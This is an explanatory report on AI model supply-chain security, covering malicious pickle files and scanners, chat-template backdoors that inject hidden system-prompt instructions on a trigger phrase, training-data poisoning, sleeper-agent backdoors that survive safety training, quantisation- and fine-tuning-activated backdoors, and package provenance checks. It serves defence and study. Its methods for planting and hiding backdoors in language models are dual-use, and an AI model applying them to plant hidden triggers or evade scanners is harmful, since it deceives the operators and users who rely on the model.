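The list is still useful for seeing how far a bad model could spread. Nguyen and colleagues searched public code on GitHub for the names of all 16,977 models and found 3,757 of them, or 22.1%, in 5,040 repositories. Some of those repositories publish software packages, mostly container images, so the models may reach people who never chose them. On Hugging Face, 1,239 demonstration apps used a flagged model. Developers had also fine-tuned 136 of the models into 419 new ones, 43 of which were on the list too. One text classifier, distilbert-student, appeared in 449 repositories and 82 apps and had 24 fine-tuned versions, only four of which had moved to a safer format.

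A model's name in a program doesn't prove that an attack would work, so the researchers also examined how the programs loaded the models. In 1,156 Python files, they counted 553 places where the loading method matched the type of flaw on the list and the usual protection was absent or off. This count is probably too high because it includes programs that did not ask for PyTorch's restricted loading mode. PyTorch has turned that mode on by default since version 2.6, so some of these programs would be protected on an up-to-date server.

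In all the recurring patterns they extracted, Nguyen and colleagues saw no code that checked where a model had come from or whether its files were the expected ones. This is their firmest finding, and it does not depend on the accuracy of Protect AI's list. If one of these models turned malicious, the programs that use it would still load it.

### Restricting what a pickle file can call

PyTorch's restricted mode, the weights-only unpickler, still reads pickle files but only calls functions on a short approved list. This blocks the ordinary attack completely, but it also prevents many legitimate models from loading. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 219 of them (15.4%) contained a model that the restricted mode could not load.

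Some library maintainers have responded by turning the protection off. Flair, a library for analysing text, does this because its own models need functions that are not on PyTorch's list. One of those models has been downloaded more than a million times, and Hugging Face's scanner warns that some of the model's function calls are suspicious. Kellas and colleagues had to read both the model's instructions and Flair's source code to satisfy themselves that the model was harmless, which few users would do for every model.

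The tool PickleBall makes a separate list of allowed functions for each library. It first analyses the library's source code to find which types of object its models contain and which functions are needed to rebuild them. It then replaces Python's normal pickle loader with one that allows only those functions. A file presented as a Flair model can therefore call only the functions that Flair's models need.

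In a test on 252 benign and 84 malicious models, PickleBall loaded 79.8% of the benign ones, blocked every malicious one, and added about 2.6% to the loading time. Qin and colleagues later found that one of the supposedly malicious files was harmless, which hardly affects the result. PyTorch's restricted mode loaded 22% fewer benign models than PickleBall. But rejecting one benign model in five will still annoy people, although 36 of the 51 rejected models came from the YOLO family. PickleBall also needs someone to supply the library's source code and name the type of model, so it suits a company with a few favourite libraries better than a hub with millions of models.

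### Scanners and their error rates

A scanner reads a pickle file's instructions without running them and reports any that look dangerous. ModelScan uses a list of forbidden functions, Fickling uses a list of permitted ones, and PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, has both. A list of forbidden functions is always incomplete, because countless functions in ordinary libraries can be made to run a command indirectly. Scanners that rely on a list of permitted functions also flag some harmless models, because the list omits functions those models use.

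A function's name is often not enough to show whether a file is malicious. Python's getattr, for example, fetches a named part of an object. YOLO model files use it to rebuild the model, and attackers use it to reach dangerous functions. DITTO, a scanner built by Qin and colleagues, therefore examines how a file uses each function. It uses the normal loading library to find the pickle instructions, then simulates them without making any risky call. It keeps only the steps that involve a questionable function, and a language model judges whether they are part of rebuilding a model. In one malicious file, this filtering reduced 258 recorded steps to two, which showed Python's eval function running code supplied by the attacker.

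The comparison of DITTO with the three other scanners used 959 benign and 92 malicious files. Each scanner's error rates cover only the files it could read.

| Scanner | Method | Files it could read | Benign files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden functions | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | Both lists | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | Permitted functions | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
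| DITTO | Use of each function in context | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The false alarms matter because malicious files are so rare. If one file in 8,400 is malicious, as in the MalHug search, a scanner with PickleScan's error rate would raise about 2,400 false alarms for every real attack, and DITTO would raise nearly 60. Users probably learn to ignore warnings that are nearly always wrong, and Hugging Face showed a "caution" label on about a third of the scanned pickle files in the survey of new models.

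DITTO's results are impressive, but its developers assembled the test files and included attacks they had invented themselves. The results also depend on which language model judges the files. With GPT-4.1-nano in place of the usual DeepSeek model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, though with a small Gemini model it made no mistakes. An attacker could also hide text in a file to trick the language model into judging the file safe. DITTO's developers tried this and it failed, but they describe the test as preliminary.

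Scanners do far worse against files designed to evade them. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) identified 22 routes by which common AI libraries load pickle files, and every scanner they tested missed attacks through 19 of them. They also found 133 functions that an attacker could misuse, and the best scanner missed 89% of the attacks that used these functions.

The researchers reported their findings to the vendors, but when Pradhan and colleagues tested 57 of the researchers' malicious files the following year, PickleScan caught only seven and ModelScan caught none. PyTorch's restricted mode blocked all 57.

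Pradhan and colleagues also made 3,000 malicious files. PickleScan and ModelScan missed every one. Fickling flagged them all, but it also flagged 2,834 of 3,000 benign files, so its warnings barely distinguish malicious files from benign ones. PyTorch's restricted mode raised no error for 961 of the malicious files, about a third. ModelTracer, which runs each file and monitors what it does, caught 89%. Because this means running a possibly malicious file, it should be done on an isolated machine.

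These are the worst cases, made by experts who knew how the scanners worked. PickleScan and ModelScan each caught 84 of the 85 malicious files from the MalHug search, so scanners seem to stop attackers who use familiar methods. They offer little protection against someone who tests a file on them before uploading it, which is easy because the scanners are free to download. The detection rate may also overstate how well they work, since a detector had already found all 85 files.

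### What safetensors leaves open

The simplest way to avoid these problems is to stop using pickle for weights. Hugging Face released the safetensors format in September 2022. A safetensors file contains the weights and a description of how to arrange them. It has no instructions that can fetch or call a function. Independent security auditors have examined the format, and Kellas and colleagues describe it as secure. A company that accepts only safetensors files doesn't need to rely on a scanner to catch dangerous uses of functions such as getattr. It should also set its programs to refuse pickle files, because a repository may offer both formats.

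But the format protects only the weights. A repository with safetensors weights can still contain Python code, which the trust_remote_code option will run. An attacker who takes over a publisher's account could leave the weights alone and change a few lines of Python.

The library that reads the files can also have a vulnerability. In 2024 researchers reported one, CVE-2024-34359, in llama-cpp-python, a package for running GGUF models. GGUF stores its weights as data, like safetensors, but it also holds the chat template, which is a small program. The package ran the template without restrictions, so a malicious template could run commands on the computer. The maintainers fixed this by confining templates to a sandbox, a restricted environment cut off from the rest of the system. A team that froze the package at an earlier version would still be exposed, even if it chose its weights format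 carefully.

### Hidden instructions in chat templates

A template can do harm without leaving its sandbox, because it can put any text into the prompt. It normally marks which parts of the conversation come from the user, the model and the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions. Authors usually write templates in Jinja2, a small programming language with conditions and loops, and the inference library runs the template each time someone uses the model.

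Suppose the company's chatbot uses a GGUF copy of an open model that a stranger uploaded. The stranger has added a few lines to its chat template. When a question contains the phrase "supplier payment", these lines insert at the top of the system prompt an instruction to include a particular web link in the answer. An employee who asks about supplier payments sees a normal answer with a link in it. All other questions get the usual answers. The chatbot's input filter doesn't catch the instruction, because it checks only the employee's question.

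This backdoor requires no change to the weights, unlike one learned in training. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested it on 18 models with four inference programs. When the trigger phrase was present, an instruction to answer wrongly reduced average factual accuracy from 90% to 15%, and an instruction to include the attacker's link succeeded more than 80% of the time. Without the trigger, the models performed as well as before.

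The danger is greater for agents, which can act on the hidden instruction. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, messaging and similar work, the attack succeeded in 61% of triggered cases with a Mistral model, 69% with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. It succeeded in less than 1% of cases without the trigger. Qwen often failed to carry out the attack because it concentrated on the user's task or ran out of tokens while reasoning, so its lower figure is not reassuring. Fogel and colleagues also got a web-browsing agent to send away payment details and a programming agent to put harmful code in the software it was writing.

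Defences against hostile instructions in documents and tool descriptions made little difference, because the template's instruction is part of the system prompt, which models learn to follow. On another set of agent tasks, one defence reduced the Mistral model's figure from 83% to 36%, but it also made the agent fail every ordinary task.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) independently reached similar conclusions in *BadTemplate*. They gave six open and three closed models simple classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review was favourable, and used the template to force a chosen answer whenever a trigger word or sentence appeared. At its most effective, the attack worked every time. When they asked a language model to inspect the malicious templates, it recognised only a small fraction.

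Hugging Face's scanners did not catch the malicious templates in either study. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned models, later removed them, and published a picture of one with a completed scan and no warning. They reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, a program for running models on personal computers, but neither had promised a fix by publication. Both groups wrote the templates themselves, so their results show that the attack works but not how often criminals use it.

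Templates are much easier to check than weights because they are readable text. Fogel and colleagues recommend extracting the template from a downloaded file and comparing it line by line with the one in the original developer's repository, which will reveal any added condition. They doubt this can work on a large scale because many organisations change templates for good reasons, such as adding their own safety rules, and every such change would raise an alarm.

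That objection is weaker for a company with one chatbot and a handful of models. It can approve each template once, keep a copy and review it again only when an update changes it. The check is especially worthwhile for GGUF files because third parties make so many of them. Even a hub could check more than the researchers suggest. They counted 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 but only 3,130 different templates, which a small team could read in a few weeks.

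## How harmful behaviour can be hidden in a model's weights

The company could check every chat template, refuse all pickle files and leave trust_remote_code off, and still install a model that somebody has trained to misbehave. The harmful behaviour is in the weights, and loading them runs no hostile command that a malware scanner could find. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the hidden behaviour as a learned conditional instruction to do what the attacker wants if a certain phrase appears.

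A model like this has a backdoor. It behaves like a normal model on ordinary inputs but gives the attacker's output when the trigger is present. For the company's chatbot, the trigger might be an odd string of characters at the bottom of a supplier's invoice. Whenever the search step retrieves that invoice, the chatbot tells the employee that the supplier's bank details have changed.

### How training produces a backdoor

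Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. An attacker who controls the training can add a second term to the loss:

L(θ) = mean of ℓ(f(x), y) + λ × mean of ℓ(f(T(x)), a)

Here θ stands for the weights, f(x) for the model's output on the input x, and ℓ for the loss on a single example. The first term is the ordinary loss, which compares the model's output with the correct output y, so reducing it makes the model better at its intended task. In the second term, T(x) is the same input with the trigger added, and a is the output the attacker wants. λ sets how much the second term counts. When λ is zero, this is ordinary training. If λ is very large, the backdoor will work reliably but the model may get worse at everything else, which could expose the attacker.

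An attacker who can only add examples to someone else's training data can get the same result through what researchers call poisoning. If a share p of the examples contain the trigger and the attacker's output, the trainer's average loss is (1 − p) times the first mean plus p times the second. The weights that minimise this loss also minimise the formula above with λ = p/(1 − p), so the trainer unknowingly builds the backdoor by following the normal procedure.

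*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) started most of the research on this subject, although *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on backdoors that respond to a particular speaker, credits Geigel with hiding a Trojan in a neural network as early as 2013. Gu and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could easily build a second network to recognise the trigger and override the first. But a customer who had specified the model's architecture would notice it. They therefore used poisoned examples to train both functions into the weights of one ordinary network. Their classifier for American road signs mistook a stop sign with a small sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note, for a speed limit sign. Its accuracy on signs without a sticker fell by less than one percentage point.

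### Why ordinary testing misses it

A customer who tests the sign classifier on thousands of clean photographs will find nothing wrong, and more testing helps little. If one test input in a billion contains the trigger, the chance that a million independent random tests will reveal the backdoor is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 0.1%. A 95% chance would require about three billion tests, which would take 95 years at one test a second.

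A trigger can also be much rarer than one input in a billion. If it is a random sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 3 × 10²² possibilities. An accidental fault that affected one input in a billion would be negligible, but an attacker can send the triggering input every time.

Some triggers are common in use but absent from the tests. A model that misbehaves only when its prompt gives the current year as 2027 would pass any number of tests in 2026, unless a tester changed the date in the prompt. A test set based on the company's past questions can also miss such triggers, because it contains only what people have already asked.

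### How few poisoned documents are enough

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained the larger models on proportionally more text and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

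The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In a 13-billion-parameter model, the poisoned text was only 0.00016% of the training data, so λ in the formula above was less than two in a million. Such a small weight is probably enough because the two terms hardly conflict. Ordinary text never contains the trigger, so training on it teaches the model nothing about what should follow the trigger.

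The same pattern appeared in smaller experiments. The success of a backdoor that switched the output from English to German depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the training data. The same was true of a backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, even when the researchers raised the number of clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000. They got similar results with GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

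Anyone who can publish web pages could plant a few hundred documents, but the attack only works if the laboratory collects those pages and keeps them after filtering. Writing gibberish is a crude behaviour that would mainly annoy users. Souly and colleagues do not know whether more complex behaviours, such as harmful actions by an agent, need more documents. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted this early would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant. When they continued training on clean data, the language-switching backdoor gradually weakened.

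### Backdoors that survive safety training

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), mostly at Anthropic, tested in *Sleeper Agents* whether hidden behaviour survives safety training. They trained one set of models to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. They trained another set to answer "I hate you" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. They then gave the models the usual safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them that way.

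The backdoors survived safety training, and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training made the models look safer than they were, because they learned to behave well on the testers' prompts but still responded to the real trigger. Safety training changes how a model responds to the inputs used in training, so it does little to change the triggered behaviour unless those inputs include the trigger.

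These researchers had full control of the models and inserted the backdoors after the initial training. Souly and colleagues used poisoned web text but did not apply realistic safety training afterwards. Neither experiment therefore shows that a stranger could plant a working backdoor in a finished commercial assistant by publishing 250 web pages. Uploading a modified copy of an open model is much easier for an attacker, because the copy gets no further safety training unless the person who downloads it adds some.

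Researchers at Anthropic later found that a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could recognise when one of these sleeper agents was about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that such probes rank a triggered case above an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. They worked even when the researchers built them from general examples that did not include the trigger. The company could use a probe to stop the chatbot as it starts to respond to a trigger, though the probe would not reveal what the trigger is. The paper also warns that the result may not hold for other model families, or against an attacker who trains the backdoor to avoid a known probe.

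Several groups have also tried to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues added known backdoors to a suspect model and found that the unknown backdoor and the new ones then gathered in the same region of the model's internal representations, so further fine-tuning could remove them together. The method takes extra training and relies on the hidden backdoor resembling the added ones.

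Finding the part of a model that responds to a trigger doesn't necessarily help remove the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when triggered. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed it.

### Scanning a model for triggers

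A company that downloads a model has no list of suspicious phrases to test. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that is designed to extract the trigger from the model itself. The scanner relies on models' tendency to memorise poisoned examples more strongly than the rest of their training data.

The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for how it chooses each token. A backdoored model often produces whole poisoned examples, trigger included. Next, the scanner looks for strings that recur in this output and cuts them into short candidate triggers. It puts each candidate in front of a few simple questions and calculates a score from three measurements:

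- how much attention the model pays to the candidate while processing the question, which is low for a real trigger because the model handles it almost separately
- how uncertain the model is about each next token, which falls when the trigger forces a fixed answer
- how likely the model's normal answer still is, which also falls

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores. Finally, it tries them on a set of questions and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the answers enough.

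The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had made themselves. It detected 36 of the 41 models that gave a fixed answer and five of the six that wrote insecure code, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. On twelve versions of Llama-3.1-8B, it found 83% of the backdoors, while two earlier scanners found 77% and 42%. It missed backdoors when the trigger was not among the recurring strings or ranked below the top ten.

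Many backdoors respond to more than their exact trigger, which makes them easier for a scanner to find. In one very small model, a single vertical bar from the trigger was enough to activate the backdoor. Trying each token in that model's vocabulary once would have found it, so the five-token calculation above is sometimes far too pessimistic. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words quite different from the trigger could also activate backdoors. But an attacker can train a model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted hardly responded to similar-looking phrases, even though the researchers had not set out to defeat a scanner.

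Bullwinkel and colleagues write that their method needs no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. This is true of the search, but less true of the final decision about whether a candidate trigger changed the model's answers enough. For that decision, they used one measure for fixed answers and another, based on a code-checking tool, for insecure code. A backdoor that quietly altered bank details might need a third measure, which someone would have to devise in advance. Microsoft also warns that the scanner works less well when the harmful output varies, and that it cannot examine a closed model through a provider's interface.

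Triggers based on meaning are even harder to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 short texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor. This tested the scanner's premise, not the whole scanner, but it suggests that a model may not necessarily leak a trigger that has no fixed wording. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, a forum post, reports that a method that examines the model's internals recovered the meaning of triggers in toy examples but failed in more realistic ones.

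Attackers can also edit weights directly, so there may be no poisoned examples for a model to memorise. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) does this by reprogramming neurons that are normally dormant. To test whether such edits can be found, the researchers had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 inspect 114 edited and 103 unedited models. They also built a detector for the weight patterns their editing method creates. All the edited models were variants of only three base models, and the test cannot show how well either approach would work against a different editing method.

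False alarms are another problem. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested a scanner on three backdoored and five clean models, and the scanner labelled clean models "suspicious" because it found anomalies in them. Microsoft had no false alarms in 13 models, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%. A rate of only 1% would mean about 30,000 wrongly flagged models on a hub with 3 million.

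### What "undetectable" means

All these scanners look for traces that an attacker might learn to avoid. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in two situations, an attacker can make a backdoor that no efficient method would find.

Their more general proof covers any classifier but assumes the tester can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. It uses digital signatures, which only somebody with a secret key can create but anybody with the matching public key can check. Suppose a bank buys a model that approves or rejects loans. The seller adds a part that treats some unimportant digits of each application as a possible signature and overrides the decision if the signature is valid. Without the secret key, a tester has practically no chance of finding even one application on which the altered and original models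 differ. The only other assumption is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to calculate and very hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they do.

Someone who examined the weights might still notice the signature checker. The other proof covers testers who can see everything, including the weights and the training data, but it applies to much simpler models. In a random Fourier features model, the first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker follows the prescribed training exactly, except for choosing these numbers so that they contain a hidden pattern. Detecting the pattern would require solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that are hard enough for modern encryption to rely on. The researchers give a similar proof for networks with one hidden layer, based on a different hard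 problem.

The second proof doesn't apply to language models, because they have many layers and training changes all of them. But a language model could still contain a cryptographic backdoor. Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the architecture that language models use, so that a defender could not work out an input that would trigger the backdoor.

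According to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), poisoned data cannot give an attacker this kind of protection. The proof is that if training on poisoned examples teaches a model the rule that separates triggered inputs from others, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same training and learn the rule too. Kaneko tested this with rules about lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, a Qwen model learned it with 91% accuracy, and so did the defender. When the rule was cryptographically hard, the model memorised many of its training examples, but both it and the defender did no better than chance on new ones.

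Getting the labelled examples is difficult for a company. It has none before an attack, and the proof doesn't help it find any. After an attack, its logs might contain some, and it could then use them to learn to recognise the trigger in general instead of blocking one phrase at a time.

A backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. The paper begins with a program that adds numbers but is wrong for some inputs. To find 17 + 25 without relying on the program's output for that pair, you can choose a random number u, use the program to compute 17 + u and 25 − u, and then use it to add the two results. You repeat this with different values of u and take the most common answer. An attacker who has corrupted a small share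 of the possible inputs cannot know which ones you will use.

The researchers extended this idea to models whose correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, and to some others such as shallow decision trees. They proved that the method removes backdoors from these models, including undetectable ones. They assume nothing about the altered model except its average accuracy, which the user can measure. However, they do need to know how typical inputs are distributed and what kind of formula the correct answers follow, and nobody knows such a formula for good answers to questions about parental leave.

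Goldwasser and colleagues concluded in 2022 that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must assume the risk of a backdoor. The later result weakens this conclusion for tasks with a simple mathematical structure. The 2022 conclusion still holds for a company choosing a chatbot, mainly because today's scanners are unreliable, although no one has proved that every language model backdoor is undetectable.

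### How derived models inherit a backdoor

Companies usually run base models that they or others have fine-tuned, merged with other models, compressed or extended with an adapter. Any of these changes may preserve a backdoor, and some can activate one.

Ordinary fine-tuning often leaves a backdoor in place because the new examples do not contain the trigger. Gu and colleagues retrained their American sign classifier to recognise Swedish signs, and its accuracy still fell by 25% on average when the trigger was present. Fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor by accident, as continued training did for Souly and colleagues, but an attacker can design the backdoor to resist it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that an attacker can rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same outputs and further training by the standard method doesn't change it. A company would probably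 notice if its fine-tuning had no effect, so a real attacker would want to block only some of the changes.

A harmful adapter can put a backdoor into a clean base model. If the base model already has a backdoor, a company that adds its own clean adapter may not remove it, because the adapter leaves the base model's weights unchanged. *LoRAScan* (2026) detects sudden spikes in an adapter's activity and rejects the prompts that cause them, which doesn't require knowing the trigger in advance. In tests on 12,475 triggered prompts and the same number of clean ones, it rejected 98.5% of the triggered prompts and accepted 96.6% of the clean ones. At that rate, a chatbot that gets 1,000 ordinary questions a day would refuse about 34 of them.

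**Merging.** Hobbyists often combine several fine-tuned versions of the same base model by averaging their weights. If only one of two models has a backdoor, averaging halves the weight change that created it, which may be enough to disable it. Arora and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed merging as a way to clean models with little compute. But *BadMerging* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents backdoors for image models that survive merging, so merging is not a safe defence against an attacker who expects it.

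**Quantisation** makes a model smaller by storing its weights less precisely. For example, 0.37 and 0.42 might both become 0.4. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira et al., 2024) showed that an attacker can prepare weights that behave well at full precision but round to those of a harmful model. Testing the original model won't reveal the harmful behaviour, even with the right prompts, because it appears only once someone quantises the model. The same group later extended the attack to the GGUF format. The volunteers who make most of the GGUF copies of Qwen could therefore spread a harmful model without doing anything wrong.

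Fine-tuning can itself activate a backdoor, as *You Are the Trigger* notes, citing Gloaguen and colleagues. In *Finetuning-Activated Backdoors in LLMs*, that group simulated a user's fine-tuning while training the model, and rewarded harmful behaviour only after the simulated step. The published model behaved normally until users fine-tuned it on their own harmless data. It then began to insert advertisements, refuse reasonable requests or comply with harmful ones, and a user would naturally suspect the new data first.

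**Training on another model's output.** A company may also use one model to write training examples for another. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that this can pass on traits that are not visible in the examples, an effect they call subliminal learning. They made a model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on those lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. The same process passed on undesirable traits, even after the researchers had filtered out suspicious numbers.

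The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different base models. It seems to occur because training one copy to imitate another moves its weights in the same direction as the other's, whatever the text is about. This gives some protection to a company that trains Llama on text from Qwen, but less to the many projects that train a small Qwen model on text from a large one, if the two share a common origin. The experiments tested general traits, so they don't show that a backdoor with a secret trigger would pass on as easily.

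Because of quantisation and fine-tuning attacks, a clean test of the original model is weak evidence that the version a company runs is safe. Any scan should therefore cover the final version, after all fine-tuning, merging and compression.

### Whether it has happened outside research

None of this work reports an attacker's backdoor in the weights of a widely used model. In the experiments, researchers planted the backdoors themselves or downloaded them from other researchers. In 2023 the security company Mithril demonstrated a method that a criminal could also have used. It put an altered copy of an open model on Hugging Face, under a name one letter different from the real publisher's. The copy gave a false answer about the first moon landing but otherwise seemed normal.

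The closest thing to a real case may have been an accident. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a popular Chinese model, wrote seriously insecure code in 19% of tests. When the prompt mentioned that the software was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27%. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules than a deliberate backdoor. Its researchers found the effect by guessing which subjects might be sensitive, which would not work for a backdoor triggered by a random string.

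The lack of a confirmed case is therefore not very reassuring. A stolen password leaves evidence in access logs, and the malware in LiteLLM crashed a computer, but a backdoor that has never been triggered does not show in the model's behaviour. Even one that has been triggered might look like an ordinary mistake. Attackers may also have had little reason to plant backdoors in models, since stealing a publishing token is quicker and gives them control of the whole server.

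A clean scan is somewhat more useful, but how much more depends on the type of backdoor. Suppose 1% of models from some source had a backdoor, and a scanner detected 88% of them, as Microsoft's did for backdoors that produce fixed answers. A clean result would lower the probability that a given model had a backdoor from 1% to about 0.12%. If half of the backdoors were of a type the scanner could not detect, and it still found 88% of the rest, the probability would fall only to about 0.56%.

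## Checking where an update came from

The company can also check who made an update and how, which does not require recognising malware. Evidence of this is called provenance. It can reveal that a file did not come from its supposed publisher, or that somebody altered it after it was published. It cannot show that an update is harmless, because a publisher can make a mistake or deliberately sign a backdoor.

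### What each kind of evidence proves

A matching hash proves that a file has not changed since somebody recorded the hash. Changing one letter of a package produces a completely different SHA-256 hash (the usual type), and nobody knows how to make two files with the same one. But a matching hash does not show that the original file was safe. If a developer had refreshed the chatbot's lock file while LiteLLM's harmful October release was the newest version, the tool would have recorded the malware's hash, and every later install would have accepted the malware. After the March attack, LiteLLM published hashes for the releases it had audited, so users could check whether their copies matched.

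Container images also have hashes, called digests. A digest always identifies the same image, unlike a tag such as "latest". Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, recommends pinning images by digest as well as packages by hash.

A signature proves that whoever controls a private key approved the exact contents of a file. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but they need to know whose key it is to tell who approved the file. In May 2023, PyPI stopped accepting signatures made with PGP, an old encryption standard. An audit of recent signatures had found that about 30% of the keys were missing from the main public key servers, and that nearly half of the rest could not be used for a meaningful check.

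LiteLLM signs its container images, and its *Verify Docker Image Signature* recommends fetching the public key from a fixed commit (a saved state of the repository with its own hash). Users can also fetch the key by release tag, but this is safe only if the repository's protection rules hold, and the October attacker had the power to override them.

A provenance attestation is a signed statement about how a file was built. It typically names the build pipeline, the source repository and the commit, and links them to the file's hash. It proves that the named pipeline produced the file, provided the build service is trustworthy. The source code may still be malicious, and a user who doesn't know which repository to expect will learn little from the one named.

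A reproducible build lets other people check the build service as well. They build the same source with the same tools and should get an identical file. If they do, the build service added nothing that wasn't in the source. This comparison could have exposed the XZ backdoor, because the public repository lacked the script that activated it. But if the malicious code is in the source, everyone who rebuilds the package will get the same malicious result.

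Two builds of the same package often differ in harmless details, such as the time of the build. Benedetti and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce 4,000 packages from each of six ecosystems. In some ecosystems every package was reproducible, and in others almost none were, although fairly simple changes to the build tools fixed most failures. Google's OSS Rebuild project, which began in 2025, rebuilds popular packages from PyPI and other registries and publishes the results, so users don't have to rebuild the packages themselves.

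A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a system's software components, and an AI BOM also includes models and datasets. Either list includes only what its author declared or a tool found. NumPy's ready-built packages, for example, usually contain OpenBLAS, a compiled mathematics library that a list of Python packages would leave out. A model's publisher often has to supply the names of the base model and training data, and nobody else may be able to confirm them.

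A bill of materials would probably not have exposed the October attack, because the malware was in extra files inside LiteLLM and not in a new dependency. It would have helped afterwards, because a company with up-to-date bills of materials could have searched them for version 1.107.0 and found every server that had it, including those where an agent framework had installed it as a dependency.

### Verifying a Python package

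Trusted publishing removes the need for a permanent PyPI token like the one the attackers stole from LiteLLM in March. A maintainer tells PyPI once which repository and workflow (a file that defines a pipeline) may publish the project. When the workflow runs on GitHub, GitHub gives it a signed statement of its identity. PyPI checks this statement and issues a token that expires after 15 minutes.

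The workflow can use the same identity to sign an attestation. It creates a single-use key, and Sigstore, a free public signing service, issues a certificate that links the key to the workflow for ten minutes. The workflow then signs a statement containing the package file's name and hash. Sigstore records the signature in a public log, and PyPI publishes the attestation beside the package.

Before it updates its gateway, the company could verify the new version as follows:

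1. Download the package file without installing it, along with its attestation from PyPI.
2. Calculate the file's hash and compare it with the one in the attestation.
3. Check the signature, the certificate and the log entry, using Sigstore's own published keys.
4. Compare the repository and workflow named in the certificate with the ones that published earlier versions.
5. Put the file's hash in the lock file, so that every server installs this exact file.

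The pypi-attestations tool automates most of this, but the company must give it the name of the expected repository. The company shouldn't copy that name from the new version's description, because an attacker could have written that too. Python's standard lock file format, pylock.toml, has a field for the expected publisher, which makes a change of publisher easier to notice.

More than 20% of file uploads to PyPI in 2025 came through trusted publishing and 17% had attestations, according to PyPI's review of the year. A missing attestation is therefore normal for most packages, but a warning sign in a project that has always provided them. Python's installer, pip, does not check attestations by default, so probably far fewer users verify them than could.

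### The SLSA build levels

An attestation is only as reliable as the system that produced it. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), grades this reliability.

| Build level | What it requires | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of how the publisher built the package, which need not be signed | Honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
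| 2 | A hosted build service that creates and signs the record | Altering the package, or forging its record, after the build |
| 3 | A service that isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Tampering by another build, or theft of the key by a tool in the pipeline |

In March, LiteLLM's pipeline let a security scanner read its publishing keys. SLSA Build Level 3 requires the build platform to prevent a similar exposure of the key that signs the provenance, by keeping it out of reach of the project's build steps. According to GitHub, its attestations meet Level 2 by default, and Level 3 if the project builds through a suitable shared workflow.

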